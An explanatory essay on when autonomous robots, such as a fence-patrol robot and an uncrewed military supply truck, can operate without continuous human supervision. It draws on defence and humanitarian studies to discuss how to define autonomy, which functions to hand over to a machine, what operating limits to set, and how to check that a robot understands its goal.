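# When autonomous robots can operate without continuous human supervision

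## Automatic, autonomous and supervised robots

An autonomous robot chooses its own actions towards a goal by sensing and interpreting its surroundings. Driverless taxis, pavement delivery robots, camera drones that follow their owner and the free-flying robots on the International Space Station are all autonomous to some degree. Engineers build such machines for places that nobody can fully describe in advance, and often so that no one has to watch them constantly. Someone must separately decide whether a particular robot may work unwatched, and be accountable for that decision. The decision depends on what the robot has to do, how accurately it interprets its situation, what happens when it fails, and whether a simpler machine would do the job.

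Armed forces have done much of the careful writing on when robots can operate without continuous human supervision, because they needed shared terms before they could agree on rules. *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014) provides policy guidance for a programme of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. Its definitions work just as well for civilian robots.

### One fence, three machines

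Suppose a depot wants a wheeled robot to patrol its fence at night.

The first candidate is remotely controlled by a guard, who sits in a hut with a video feed and a joystick. *Autonomous Systems*, Williams and Scharre's NATO volume for defence policymakers, reproduces an American standards body's definition under which such a machine takes no initiative and needs its user's input all or nearly all the time. Whether a robot carries a person does not indicate how autonomous it is. A Predator drone has no pilot aboard, but it needs a large crew on the ground.

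The second candidate is automatic. It follows a painted line around the fence at walking pace, stops when its bumper touches something, and sounds an alarm when its heat sensor reads above a set value. The third is autonomous. The guard tells it to find out by dawn whether anyone has cut or crossed the fence, to stay on the property, and to touch nobody. The robot works out its route, its pace and which spots to check again.

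Suppose a tree falls across the path of a robot patrolling a fence. If a guard is steering the robot with a joystick, the guard drives it around the tree. An automatic robot stops at the trunk and stays there until someone comes. An autonomous robot finds another route, and a good one goes first to the stretch of fence that the tree may have flattened.

Kuptel and Williams define autonomous functioning as completing a task without human intervention, through "behaviours resulting from the interaction of computer programming with the external environment". An automatic function also needs no human intervention, but it runs on fixed inputs, rules and outputs that it cannot adapt along the way, so its behaviour is largely predictable. A line-following robot and an autonomous patrol robot can therefore both work without a person, but only the patrol robot can adapt to its surroundings.

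Automatic machines can be sophisticated. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driverless underground train, which responds differently to different inputs but cannot deviate from its rules. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford textbook, describes a welding robot that continually corrects its own motor commands. It still counts as automation because engineers have arranged the factory around it so that only the variations they foresaw can occur.

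The boundary between automatic and autonomous robots is harder to define. Williams, who co-wrote the 2014 guidance, proposes in his chapter of the NATO volume that an automatic system always gives the same output for the same inputs and conditions, while an autonomous one may not. Taken literally, this test would classify a robot as automatic if its route-planning software were wholly deterministic, even though such software can lead a robot round a tree that nobody foresaw. Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, gives a more useful criterion, that an autonomous robot pursues its goal through events its designers never modelled, adapting or replanning as it goes. Even so, people classify the same machine differently. Scharre's chapter in Williams and Scharre groups self-driving cars with programmable thermostats as "automated", while Gammelli and colleagues treat them as a leading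 case of autonomy.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

Kuptel and Williams argue against using the phrase "autonomous system" because a machine is autonomous only in certain functions, such as navigation or fuel management. A machine may have an enormous number of functions, and the phrase does not specify which ones are autonomous. It also distracts from how much human control is necessary and how much is possible, which is what matters to lawyers and engineers. They compare it to calling a vehicle "radio-enabled", which might have made sense when radios were new. They concede that the phrase is too common to abolish, and "autonomous robot" is still useful shorthand for a robot whose functions under discussion are autonomous.

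It is more useful to ask whether a particular function is autonomous than whether the whole robot is, because one robot can combine different kinds of control. The patrol robot, for example, steers autonomously but charges automatically, driving to the dock whenever its battery falls below a set level, whatever else is happening. A human guard decides whether to call the police.

Scharre separates three things that people mean by "autonomy": the relationship between person and machine, the sophistication of the machine's decision-making, and the kind of decision it makes. Each can vary independently. He compares a toaster with a landmine. Both work by a simple mechanical switch and run without human involvement once someone has set them, so the difference in danger comes entirely from the task. A robot therefore does not become riskier merely by becoming more sophisticated, and even a very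 simple machine can be too dangerous to leave unsupervised.

### What a general goal leaves open

A general goal is an instruction that specifies the desired result and its limits but lets the robot choose the steps. Kuptel and Williams see this as one of the attractions of autonomy, because the operator can give the robot goals instead of detailed instructions. Goodrich et al. similarly describe one common view of the autonomous robot, in which it follows orders that may not specify exactly which steps the task requires.

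Engineers at MIT built a system that lets underwater robots plan their own missions. Sending such a robot on a mission had previously meant writing scripts of low-level commands, which the World Economic Forum's *The research that gives robots cognitive control* (2015) described as tedious and time-consuming. With the new system, an engineer could give the robot a list of places to explore, a time limit, and physical restrictions such as a minimum distance above the sea floor. According to Electronics Online's *Robots plan underwater missions autonomously* (2015), the robot then chose which places to visit and in what order, and could drop a task if something unforeseen stopped it from finishing.

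A robot that may drop tasks must decide which ones matter less, and the engineer may not learn what it chose until it surfaces. The instruction to "find out whether anyone has crossed" the fence similarly leaves the robot to decide whether a fox counts, and whether to skip the south side in order to check the north side thoroughly.

Autonomous robots vary in how much freedom they have. At the lower end, according to Van Lier and colleagues, a robot finds the best strategy for a goal someone else has set. A more advanced robot also sets itself sub-goals. For instance, the patroller might decide that it first needs to learn what the gate normally looks like in the rain. Robots assigned simply to keep learning go further still, but Van Lier and colleagues consider them remote from what applied robotics needs. They regard choosing the final goal as a mark of full or human autonomy.

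In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen writes that people decide what a military machine should do and within which constraints, and the machine acts within those limits. He calls this bounded autonomy, by analogy with the economist Herbert Simon's bounded rationality. Simon argued that people cope with a complex world by using a simplified model of it. A robot also relies on a simplified model, and it is autonomous only with respect to that model.

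### Situational awareness

The quality of that model depends on the robot's situational awareness, a term from research on people, much of it on pilots. In work on soldiers, the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, used a 1988 definition by the engineer Mica Endsley with three levels: perceiving the elements in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. The Academies stressed that comprehension includes working out what each piece of information means for one's own goals. *From SLAM to Situational Awareness* (2021) applied the three levels to mobile robots, with one software component for each.

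At the fence, perception means detecting a warm upright shape beside a post, a gap in the wire, and the robot's own position and remaining charge. Comprehension means classifying the shape as a person and the gap as a fresh cut, since the wire was whole on the previous lap, and relating both to the question the robot has to answer by dawn. Projection means predicting that the person will reach the storehouse within a minute and that the robot's planned route would put it in the person's way, which its instructions forbid.

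A robot can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Schraagen gives an example from driving. When a cyclist approaches fast from the left and avoids eye contact, Schraagen waits, although he has the right of way. If the cyclist looks at him and slows down, he may go. A camera would detect the cyclist equally well in both cases, but the cyclist's behavior means something different in each. An electrician mending the wire under a work order poses the same problem for the patrol robot, because the electrician and a thief look much alike on a heat sensor.

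The line-following robot has perception in a limited sense, since its sensor registers heat, but it has no goal to relate the reading to.

Gammelli and colleagues describe autonomy as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, but show that in a real machine these three levels do not run one after another. On a small drone, software may detect objects about 30 times a second, replan the path 10 times, update the three-dimensional map only twice, and correct the flight around 200 times. The flight controller therefore makes about a hundred corrections using the same map. No person could approve corrections at that rate, so even a closely supervised drone carries out its lowest-level functions without human approval.

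Under NATO's official definition, which Schraagen reproduces, a system is autonomous if it functions in accordance with desired goals, without outside intervention and within programmed parameters, on the basis of acquired knowledge and "an evolving situational awareness". He objects that the definition leaves open who sets the goals and what it would mean for a machine to have such awareness. Read broadly, it would even cover the close-in guns that have defended warships since the 1970s without any artificial intelligence. The review *AI Awareness* (2025) points out that explaining a machine's behaviour by its situational awareness can also become circular. If a robot takes a sensible route around a fence, its understanding of the fence can explain the route only if there is separate evidence of that understanding.

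### Who is watching, and when

Human supervision is usually described in terms of a loop. In Scharre's account, a person is in the loop when the machine works for a while, then stops and waits for human input. A person is on the loop when the machine runs by itself while someone watches and can step in. A person is out of the loop when the machine runs by itself and nobody can step in. The guard is in the loop if the patrol robot halts at the cut wire and asks before going closer. The guard is on the loop if the robot carries on while the guard tracks it on a map, ready to press the stop button. The guard is out of the loop if the robot enters a culvert where no radio reaches. As with autonomy, the labels apply to functions, so the same robot can have the guard out of the loop for steering and in the loop for calling the police.

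Many real robots fit none of the three labels, because often nobody is watching them but somebody could step in if called. According to *Building Strong Semiautonomous Systems*, a robot vacuum cleaner needs a person when it gets stuck in a tight corner, has to change floors, or diagnoses a sensor fault that only a technician can repair. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, ranks robots partly by whether they need continuous supervision. A person supervises continuously at the second and third levels, even though a third-level robot already performs complex tasks as well as a human. Supervision eases only at the fourth level, because the robot is as reliable as an expert and consults people when it finds that it needs to.

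Continuous supervision means that a person watches throughout and can step in at any moment. Under intermittent supervision, a person sets the task and occasionally checks on the robot or receives alerts, but does not watch in between. "Without continuous supervision" includes all intermittent supervision, as well as robots that nobody can reach until they return.

These arrangements place very different demands on the robot. If the guard looks in every hour and needs ten minutes to reach the robot, a mistake can run for seventy minutes. If the guard sleeps until an alert comes, safety depends on the robot comprehending that something is wrong, and that comprehension may itself have failed. With no contact at all, the only protections are the operating limits and the fallback that people set beforehand. The operating limits are the places, times, conditions and tasks within which the robot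 may act, and the fallback might be stopping or returning to the dock.

Li writes that autonomy is always supervised, and *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (2015) quotes a definition in which human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". This is true if supervision includes setting the task and reading the log the next morning. But supervision in that sense covers both a guard at the stop button and a guard asleep at home, and the 2015 text goes on to call for a closer analysis of what the term means. When deciding whether to leave a robot alone, how long it will go unwatched and who can intervene during that time matter more than whether it is called supervised.

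### The comparison with an automatic system

Kuptel and Williams write that the benefits of autonomy include a lighter workload for operators and the ability to keep working when a data link drops. But autonomy also makes robots less predictable. Schraagen expects that commanders would refuse a weapon able to change its own rules, because they could not predict what it would do and so could not trust it. Scharre observes that experienced soldiers prefer a less capable weapon that always works to a new one that sometimes fails.

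The problem can also often be avoided. In their book on building autonomous robots, Gammelli and colleagues say that in many cases it is better to narrow the task or structure the surroundings so that the machine has no autonomous decisions to make. The depot's owner could fell the trees near the path, or replace the patrol with a vibration-sensing cable along the fence. If either option catches intruders as well as the autonomous robot would, the owner has no reason to accept a machine whose movements nobody can state in advance.

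The standard to examine is therefore that an autonomous robot should be more effective, more comprehensive and more ethically adequate than an automatic system at the same job.

A robot is more effective if it achieves the stated result better. At the fence, this means finding more of the real breaches and raising fewer false alarms. It is more comprehensive if it covers the full range of situations the task presents, including the fallen tree, the fog and the electrician. Autonomy does not guarantee this. Kuptel and Williams warn that designers usually tune the algorithms behind autonomous functions to situations they have modelled and tested well, which can make the functions less resilient when something unanticipated happens. Scharre calls machine intelligence brittle for the same reason. A robot is ethically more adequate if its conduct better meets the legal and moral duties attached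 to the task, and if someone remains answerable for it. A robot that caught every burglar but also filmed the neighbours' bedrooms would be effective without being ethically adequate.

One argument for requiring an autonomous robot to behave more ethically than an automatic one, rather than just as well, is that its owner has to answer for actions that nobody listed beforehand. The owner of a line-follower could have foreseen everything it did. But a strict reading of this requirement seems too strong for tasks that involve few duties to anyone. A survey of an empty stretch of seabed leaves little room for ethical improvement, so a strict reading would rule out an autonomous robot even if it mapped twice the area. The ethical requirement matters most where the robot can hurt or watch people.

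Kuptel and Williams recommend comparing the cost of each system against several baselines, and the same advice applies to performance. Besides the automatic system, one baseline is a robot steered by a guard with a joystick, which can also get around the fallen tree. If the autonomous robot does better than the line-follower but worse than the guard, the case for using it depends on how scarce guards are and how often the radio link fails.

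## Choosing which functions to hand over, and within what limits

The choice of functions comes first, because a planner can't compare an autonomous robot with an automatic one without knowing which functions each would perform. The planner can list the robot's functions, ask what would happen if the robot decided wrongly in each, and then set limits of place, time, task and environment that make a wrong decision tolerable. A function for which the planner can find no such limits stays with a person or goes to an automatic device. Much of the reasoning behind these steps comes from three studies written for armed forces between 2012 and 2016, although none combines the steps into a single procedure.

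Suppose an army wants to send an uncrewed truck with food and water to an outpost 30 kilometres away, on a road that crosses open country, skirts a village and passes a checkpoint where soldiers search civilian cars. A reasonable rule for listing the truck's functions is to split a function wherever a mistake would have a different kind of consequence, or wherever a different person would make the decision in a crewed truck. "Driving" is too coarse an entry, because it covers both following an empty road and edging through a crowd. Steering round a pothole and leaving the approved road should also be separate entries, because a driver does the first without asking anybody but radios a superior before doing the second. The list doesn't need an entry as fine as "turning the front wheels", since nobody would want to decide about that separately.

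### Who decides what, and when

Instead of making such a list, armed forces have often given a whole vehicle one level of autonomy, much as Li ranks robots. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, recommended that the Pentagon abandon this practice. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels and found them of little help to designers. The levels go back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who used them in early work for NASA to describe how a person and a computer were sharing work at a given moment. Planners later treated them as a ranking and assigned each vehicle one level for a whole mission.

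The supply truck, like the patrol robot, combines several kinds of control, and the mixture may change within minutes, so a single number cannot describe it. The Defense Science Board also saw the ladder cause practical harm. Developers concentrated on the machine's functions and neglected how people would work with it, so armed forces had to fill the gaps with extra staff.

Under its replacement, which has no numbers, a planner asks who would otherwise make each decision, whether the vehicle's operator, a section leader or the mission commander. The planner also considers when in the mission the decision falls, because the right answer may differ between setting out, travelling and arriving, and what the wider organisation loses when one function improves. For the truck, the operator steers, the section leader decides whether to take another road, and the commander decides whether to cancel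 the delivery. Software could make any of these decisions while people kept the others.

This approach also reveals functions that people perform needlessly. In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that the armed services were underusing proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, or returning to base when communications fail. Small drones often needed two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch the video. The board argued that, with existing software, a soldier could tell a drone to find a certain class of object in a certain area, and one part-time operator could handle several drones.

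The framework gives planners questions but no rule for answering them. It sets no threshold of risk or reliability at which a function should pass to the machine, and the Defense Science Board called it a "candidate" and a point of departure. Four years later, the board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) still included a framework for assigning tasks to people and machines among the practices the Pentagon should develop. In 2024 researchers were still proposing such frameworks, including one in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) that has the division of functions between people and AI as one component.

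Other people must be able to understand the list of autonomous functions, even though there is no agreed method for drawing it up. Kuptel and Williams note that countries in a coalition will have different rules about autonomy within their borders. If the truck's road crosses an ally's sector, the ally needs to know which functions are autonomous and which decisions the truck may make. Kuptel and Williams recommend an agreed standard for expressing the level of human control, but do not supply one.

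### What happens if the robot decides wrongly

For Kuptel and Williams, the division of control between person and machine is the most important trade-off in using autonomy. They give five factors for settling it:

- the type of decision
- the command relationship between person and machine
- the operating environment
- the type of risk if the machine decides wrongly
- the particular military benefit, such as faster decisions or less danger to soldiers

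They do not rank the factors or say how to weigh them. It makes sense to start with the risk of a wrong decision, because it can settle the matter by itself. Even a small benefit justifies handing over a function when a mistake would do very little harm, but if a mistake could kill a bystander, the benefit has to be large and the limits tight, and sometimes no benefit will be enough. Kuptel and Williams write that the necessary human control depends partly on the level of tolerable risk, but they do not say who decides what is tolerable, or how.

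For each function, the planner needs to know who a mistake would harm, whether anyone could undo it, and how long it would continue before someone noticed. A truck that picks a slow road loses an hour, but if it picks a mined track it loses its cargo, and soldiers may have to risk the same track to recover it. Obstacle avoidance includes avoiding both rocks and children, but the answers differ so much that the planner should treat these as separate functions.

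A function's record of working properly is not enough to answer these questions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) looked at civilian robots for lessons about weapons in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). The report distinguishes reliability, meaning how seldom a system fails, from predictability, meaning how well people can tell what it will do in particular circumstances. An anti-personnel mine may reliably go off every time something heavy enough presses on it, and people understand its mechanism, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. A truck that brakes for every object in its path could be just as reliable, but nobody could say in advance where it would stop or whose way it would block.

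The ICRC therefore concludes that, as a general rule, the more complex the task and the environment, the more direct human control is needed and the less autonomy people can tolerate, above all where a failure could kill, injure or damage property. This is because a robot's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its design, and engineers cannot test it in every situation. The more its surroundings vary, the more often it will meet a situation that nobody tested. An aircraft's autopilot is much easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, partly because there is less to react to in the air than on a street.

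The difficulty with the rule is that complexity strengthens the case for handing a function over as well as the case for keeping it. An automatic machine is often enough in a simple environment, such as the patrol robot that can follow a painted line unless a fallen tree blocks it, but the ICRC acknowledges that robots need more adaptability in more complex surroundings. The rule also doesn't account for how well a person would do the same job. An operator who is tired, or who sees the road through a delayed video link, may handle a complex street worse than software does. The rule is most convincing as a warning that those who want to hand over a function in a complex setting must justify doing so. It doesn't set a permanent limit, and the ICRC itself notes that developers are trying to raise the level of autonomy that people can tolerate in such settings.

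That ceiling can move, as a table of projected capabilities in the Defense Science Board's 2016 study shows. The study rated route-finding as already available, obstacle avoidance as likely in the near term, and navigation in dense, changing surroundings as something that might arrive in the long term. Driverless taxis now work in city traffic, so that timeline is out of date. But an army can't assume its own vehicles will do as well. According to the same study, companies can often arrange or map the surroundings beforehand, start with the easy parts of a job and leave the hard parts to people. An army may have to use a road it hasn't prepared or mapped, while an opponent tries to fool the truck.

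### What the rest of the organisation pays

Improving one function can make others worse. Section 1's warning about algorithms tuned to familiar situations is one case, and the Defense Science Board's 2012 study lists it among five such trade-offs:

| What the designer balances | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Best performance in expected situations against resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes brittle |
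| Efficiency against thoroughness in following a plan | The system stays locked into a plan that no longer fits |
| Central against distributed decisions | Coordination takes more and more people |
| Local detail against the wider picture | Data overload slows decisions |
| Short-term against long-term goals | Cooperation between people and machines breaks down |

The trade-off about plans matters particularly to the truck. Planning software saves computation by relying on assumptions, but those assumptions can keep it from detecting changes. A truck that assumes every bridge on its map is standing will plan quickly, and its plans will be good as long as no bridge has fallen. Checking every bridge by drone before each trip would be thorough, but it would require someone to operate the drones.

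Unmanned aircraft have repeatedly required extra staff. Planners had expected to keep about 20 drone patrols, or orbits, in the air, but commanders came to want 85 round the clock. The Defense Science Board reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. The growing volume of data from the Predator drone required 30 per cent more analysts, while only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. People still largely flew these aircraft by remote control, so the figures show less about autonomy than about how a new capability increases demand. Handing over the right function could also save money. The same study estimated that automatic take-off and landing could save 30 per cent of the Predator's operating costs.

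Kuptel and Williams deliberately left cost off their list of autonomy's benefits because they found very little rigorous analysis of it. They also noted that people comparing crewed and uncrewed vehicles often assume the job will be done the way the crewed vehicle did it. Their list does include cheaper training, which is plausible for a single skill but does not show that an army saves money overall. They recommend counting costs over the whole life of each system.

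A formula for safe supervision shows why the savings are uncertain. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, take it from research by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people needed, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads on them, such as cameras or weapons. The last person is a safety officer. A truck with one camera system would need three people, and four such trucks would need nine. An army that replaces a driver and a guard with three supervisors has moved soldiers out of danger, which may justify the change, but it has not saved labour. It saves labour only if it hands over some functions so completely that nobody has to watch them.

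Keeping a person available as a backup also takes resources. Kuptel and Williams advise developers to always keep the option of increasing or reducing human control according to the risk. In 2016 the Defense Science Board described a system that could run either entirely under human control or entirely on its own as an extreme and costly outcome. For the truck, the choice is between keeping a full set of remote driving controls for the whole route and keeping them only for the parts where someone is likely to need them.

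### Delegating within boundaries

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study defines autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity that may act "within specific boundaries". Under this definition, someone must delegate each function and set its boundaries for the delegation to be proper. Only people may change the parameters of the mission or the rules of engagement, which set out when a force may use violence.

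Choosing a means is sometimes hard to distinguish from changing the mission. If the direct road is blocked and every other road would make the truck six hours late, choosing a road may be more than a navigation decision, because the outpost may need the water by noon and a commander might prefer to send a helicopter. The truck's instructions should therefore include the latest useful arrival time, and the truck should request a human decision when it cannot arrive by then.

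Boundaries help only if someone can tell when the truck has crossed them. The Defense Science Board requires a design that lets people or other machines easily determine whether a deployed system is working reliably and within its "envelope of competence", and take action if it is not. Getting a robot to detect the limits of its own competence is a technical problem in itself, but the requirement already affects which functions to hand over. If mud on a sensor could make the truck miss pedestrians, and neither the truck nor its operator would notice the mud, obstacle avoidance is not ready to be handed over on muddy roads.

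The study names six barriers to trusting such systems, and most of them concern what people can find out:

- The machine may sense and reason so differently from a person that its mistakes are hard to imagine beforehand.
- It may not know its own condition or notice a change in its surroundings, such as false satellite positions sent by an opponent.
- People may be unable to observe it, predict it, redirect it or reconstruct its reasoning afterwards.
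- Person and machine may be pursuing different goals. In several airliner accidents in the 1990s the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was trying to climb away for another attempt.
- The controls and displays may be too slow or clumsy for an urgent situation.
- A machine that learns may outgrow the tests it once passed.

A planner can check each function against these barriers. Braking avoids most of them, because an operator can see whether the truck has stopped and a log can record what triggered the brakes. Choosing a new road avoids fewer, since the operator may see only that the truck is turning left and not know why.

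The Defense Science Board observes that operating boundaries depend on the situation and may shift, and it calls for models, tools and data to deal with this. It does not specify how to draw the envelope of competence, how certain anyone must be that the system is inside it, or how quickly someone must act when the system is outside it. Until the models, tools and data exist for a given robot, a cautious planner has to set the operating limits well inside the conditions in which the robot has passed its tests.

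### Limits on the machine, its surroundings and its handling

Limits make the consequences of autonomy more predictable by reducing the range of situations a robot can encounter. The ICRC recommends constraining the task, the environment, the time of operation and the area. Time matters because surroundings change. A road that is empty at six in the morning may be full of schoolchildren at eight. Factories have long used limits like these. Under an American safety standard, barriers or cages keep people away from industrial robots, and a robot must stop if someone enters its area while it is running by itself. Robots that share a workspace with people slow down when someone comes near, and some factories make mobile robots take the same route every time.

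Armed forces already limit autonomous weapons in similar ways. Most of those in use defend ships or bases against incoming projectiles, and the vast majority do not move about. The ICRC notes that operators usually switch on the weapons' autonomous modes for short periods.

Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, sort such measures into three groups. Limits on the weapon restrict its types of target, where and for how long it operates, and the effects it can produce, and they include mechanisms that shut it down if something goes wrong. Limits on the environment keep civilians away, for example with exclusion zones, fences and warnings. The third group, human-machine interaction, lets people supervise the weapon and intervene. All three are meant to compensate for the user's uncertainty about exactly whom or what an autonomous weapon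 will strike, where and when, since its surroundings trigger it.

The supply truck carries no weapon, but its sender has a milder version of the same problem. When the truck leaves the depot, nobody knows who will be standing in the road. The three groups apply easily to the truck as well. The army can limit its speed, close a lane to other traffic, or have a soldier take the controls.

Each group can partly make up for weaknesses in the others. If an opponent might jam the radio and prevent anyone from intervening, the army has to rely more on limits built into the machine. If the army cannot keep civilians off the road, supervision and low speed become more important. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the mix depends on how predictable, observable and controllable the surroundings are, whether an adversary is present, how complex the system is, and how well its users understand it.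 The need for supervision can also vary during a mission. A weapon may need less supervision while travelling to its search area, if no adversary is present, than while armed and searching for targets.

SIPRI and the ICRC applied this reasoning to fictional cases on land, at sea and in the air at a workshop in June 2019. They found that probably no single combination of measures fits every situation. In general, they ask that the user have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and exercise judgement in using force. Boulanin and colleagues put no number on that certainty and think writing detailed technical criteria into international rules might be counterproductive. That may be sensible for a treaty, which has to outlast the technology, but a planner sending out a particular truck still needs a figure for its maximum speed.

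### A supply truck, function by function

Basic physics can supply one. A vehicle moving at speed v travels a distance d before it stops:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the rate at which they slow the vehicle. Suppose the loaded truck takes half a second to react and slows by 4 metres per second every second on gravel. It needs about 31 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, and about 43 from 60. If its sensors reliably detect a person at 40 metres, it can travel at 50 but not at 60. In dust that cuts the range to 15 metres, the truck has to slow to about 30 kilometres an hour, from which it stops in 13 metres. Because the speed limit depends on the environment, the truck needs a way to measure its current detection range.

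The table applies the whole procedure to the truck. Its figures are illustrative, and an army would have to obtain its own from trials.

| Function | If the truck decides wrongly | Limits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | The cargo arrives late or not at all, and a recovery crew may face danger | A surveyed road, one trip, in daylight; the truck reports if it is unsure of its position | The truck, with nobody watching |
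| Avoiding obstacles | A rock breaks an axle; a collision kills someone | 50 km/h with 40 metres of clear view and 30 km/h with 15; no leaving the road surface | The truck steers round objects; a fixed rule makes it brake for anything that might be a person |
| Rerouting | The truck enters a mined track, or a village street it cannot handle | Only roads that the section leader approved that day; same destination; arrival before a set time | The truck chooses among approved roads; the section leader decides about any other |
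| Meeting civilians at the checkpoint | The truck injures someone, blocks an ambulance or causes a panic | A separate lane with barriers and signs; walking pace; no entry until a soldier signals | A soldier at the checkpoint |

Navigation is the easiest function to hand over. Mistakes usually develop slowly and show up on a map, and an alert can bring in an operator before much harm is done. If the truck only follows a stored path, navigation is automatic rather than autonomous, and the army needs nothing more advanced on that stretch.

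Obstacle avoidance is more dangerous, but it is harder to leave to a person. At 50 kilometres an hour the truck covers almost 14 metres a second, and an operator whose video arrives a second late has lost a third of the available distance before seeing anything. The truck therefore has to react by itself, and people have to be protected by limiting its speed and keeping it on the road. A fixed rule suits braking for people, because soldiers and villagers can more easily understand a truck that always stops than one that calculates whether a shape is likely to move aside, even if the second may be more sophisticated.

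If the truck must stop for people, an opponent can halt it by standing in the road. The Defense Science Board warned in 2016 that adversaries might turn safety features such as returning to base against their owners. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance on a fast road with traffic behind. These risks don't justify driving at people, but they are reasons to keep valuable cargo off routes where an ambush is likely and to decide beforehand where the truck may stop.

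Rerouting can take the truck outside the limits set for its other functions. The army tested obstacle avoidance on a wide gravel road with few people. If the truck detours around a fallen bridge through the village on market day, it will be on a narrow, crowded street, where those tests are little evidence that it can avoid obstacles. The section leader should therefore approve an alternative road only if every other function is allowed to operate there too. Rerouting also depends on fresh information. Kuptel and Williams observe that autonomy reduces the number of commands a vehicle needs but may increase its dependence on other data links. A truck that has not received this morning's mine warning may choose a mined road, so its list of approved roads should expire after a few hours.

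At the checkpoint, dealing with people is harder than detecting them. A human driver can lean out of the window, apologise, and understand that a shouting man wants the truck to move because his wife is in labour. Kuptel and Williams advise designers to expect people who speak other languages and have different experience of machines, and suggest communicating through speech, gestures, displays or touch. They add that appearance matters. A bomb-disposal robot that looks like a toy may attract children, and a heavily armed evacuation vehicle may scare away the people it is meant to help. A driverless truck moving slowly through a queue could also attract children or scare people away.

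Separate lanes and walking pace would reduce the danger, but the truck still could not interpret what people want. Soldiers are already at the checkpoint, so putting one of them in charge of the truck for 200 metres takes little extra effort. A short-range control also works when a long-distance link is slow. If the soldier does not signal, the truck waits outside the checkpoint, where planners have made sure it blocks nobody.

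The truck can then drive most of the route without continuous supervision, with a section leader on call and a soldier in charge for a few minutes. This allocation applies only to this truck, road and cargo. If the army replaces the water with fuel, the list of functions stays the same, but a crash near the village could start a fire. The planner then has to reassess the consequences and may well remove the road past the village from the approved list.

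## Checking that the robot understands its goal and its situation

Limits protect people only if the robot can apply them. A rule that a supply truck must brake for anything that might be a person depends on the truck's software being able to detect people, and an arrival deadline depends on it being able to estimate when the truck will arrive. Before leaving a robot unwatched, its owner has to check how it turns an instruction into movement and how well it interprets its surroundings. The owner also has to check whether the robot can recognise a situation it can't handle, because nobody will be there to notice.

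### From a goal to a movement

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) separates transient goals, which a machine completes and then sets aside, from invariant goals, which it must respect throughout. For the patrol robot, inspecting the fence by dawn is a transient goal, while staying on the property and touching nobody are invariant goals. A robot needs both kinds. The patrol robot could obey both of the guard's rules by sitting at its dock all night, but it would not inspect the fence.

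The first step is to translate the instruction into a goal the robot can test and constraints it can monitor. "Touch nobody" might become a minimum distance from anything the software classifies as a person. "Find out whether anyone has cut or crossed the fence" might become "photograph every metre of wire and compare it with last night's photographs". A robot can meet the translated goal and still miss the intent of the instruction. It may photograph every metre with a broken lamp, so that half the pictures are black. Even clear photographs would not reveal somebody who climbed over without damaging the wire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives a domestic example, in which a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are both on the counter. Choosing the metal bowl follows the instruction but may start a fire.

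Next the robot builds a model of its surroundings and its position in them. An error in this model affects every later step. For example, if the map puts the property line two metres too far out, the robot could trespass while its log shows that it never left the depot.

The robot then plans. Sifakis compares planning to a game in which the machine controls only its own moves and has to anticipate those of pedestrians, other vehicles and the weather. A plan can go wrong even when the prediction is right, because predicting what might happen doesn't determine what the machine should do when goals conflict. The patrol robot may correctly predict that waiting for an electrician to finish will leave the south fence unchecked at dawn, but the guard's instruction doesn't specify whether waiting or checking the fence matters more.

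A robot can fail to carry out a good plan. When Ren and colleagues tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen, it reached a correct plan in 87 per cent of trials, with human help when it asked, but completed the task in only 76 per cent. About one in eight correctly planned tasks therefore failed during physical execution.

The last step is replanning. According to Gammelli and colleagues, a robot's observations should ideally match what it expected under its current plan, and a mismatch should lead it to revise the plan. This step fails if the robot doesn't notice that an action has gone wrong or has already succeeded. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told robot arms to shake a pepper pot twice and put it back on the table, but the arms kept shaking it.

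Many newer robots merge these steps in a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Gammelli and colleagues point out that such a robot still has to perceive, decide and act in some way, but may contain no separate map or plan to inspect. An owner can keep the robot's top-level decisions in a readable form, test its behaviour, or preferably do both.

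### Orders that a person can read

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, have developed the first approach for underwater robots. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) starts from existing naval practice, in which a ship's crew follows written orders under loose supervision and the people who issued the orders remain responsible for them. The researchers want missions that an accountable person can understand first and a robot can execute second.

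Their software has three levels, modelled on the crew of a submarine. The lowest level operates rudders and engines in real time, as the enlisted crew would. The middle level, which corresponds to the officers on watch, combines those operations into behaviours such as holding a course, avoiding obstacles or searching an area, and maintains the model of the surroundings. The top level, which corresponds to the commanding officer, only chooses the next goal.

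The top level uses no numbers and doesn't track time or position continuously. It receives one of three reports from the middle level: the robot has achieved the goal, it has failed, or it can't continue without breaking a constraint. Each report leads to a fixed next step, so the same reports always produce the same sequence of goals, and a person can work through every possible sequence before launch.

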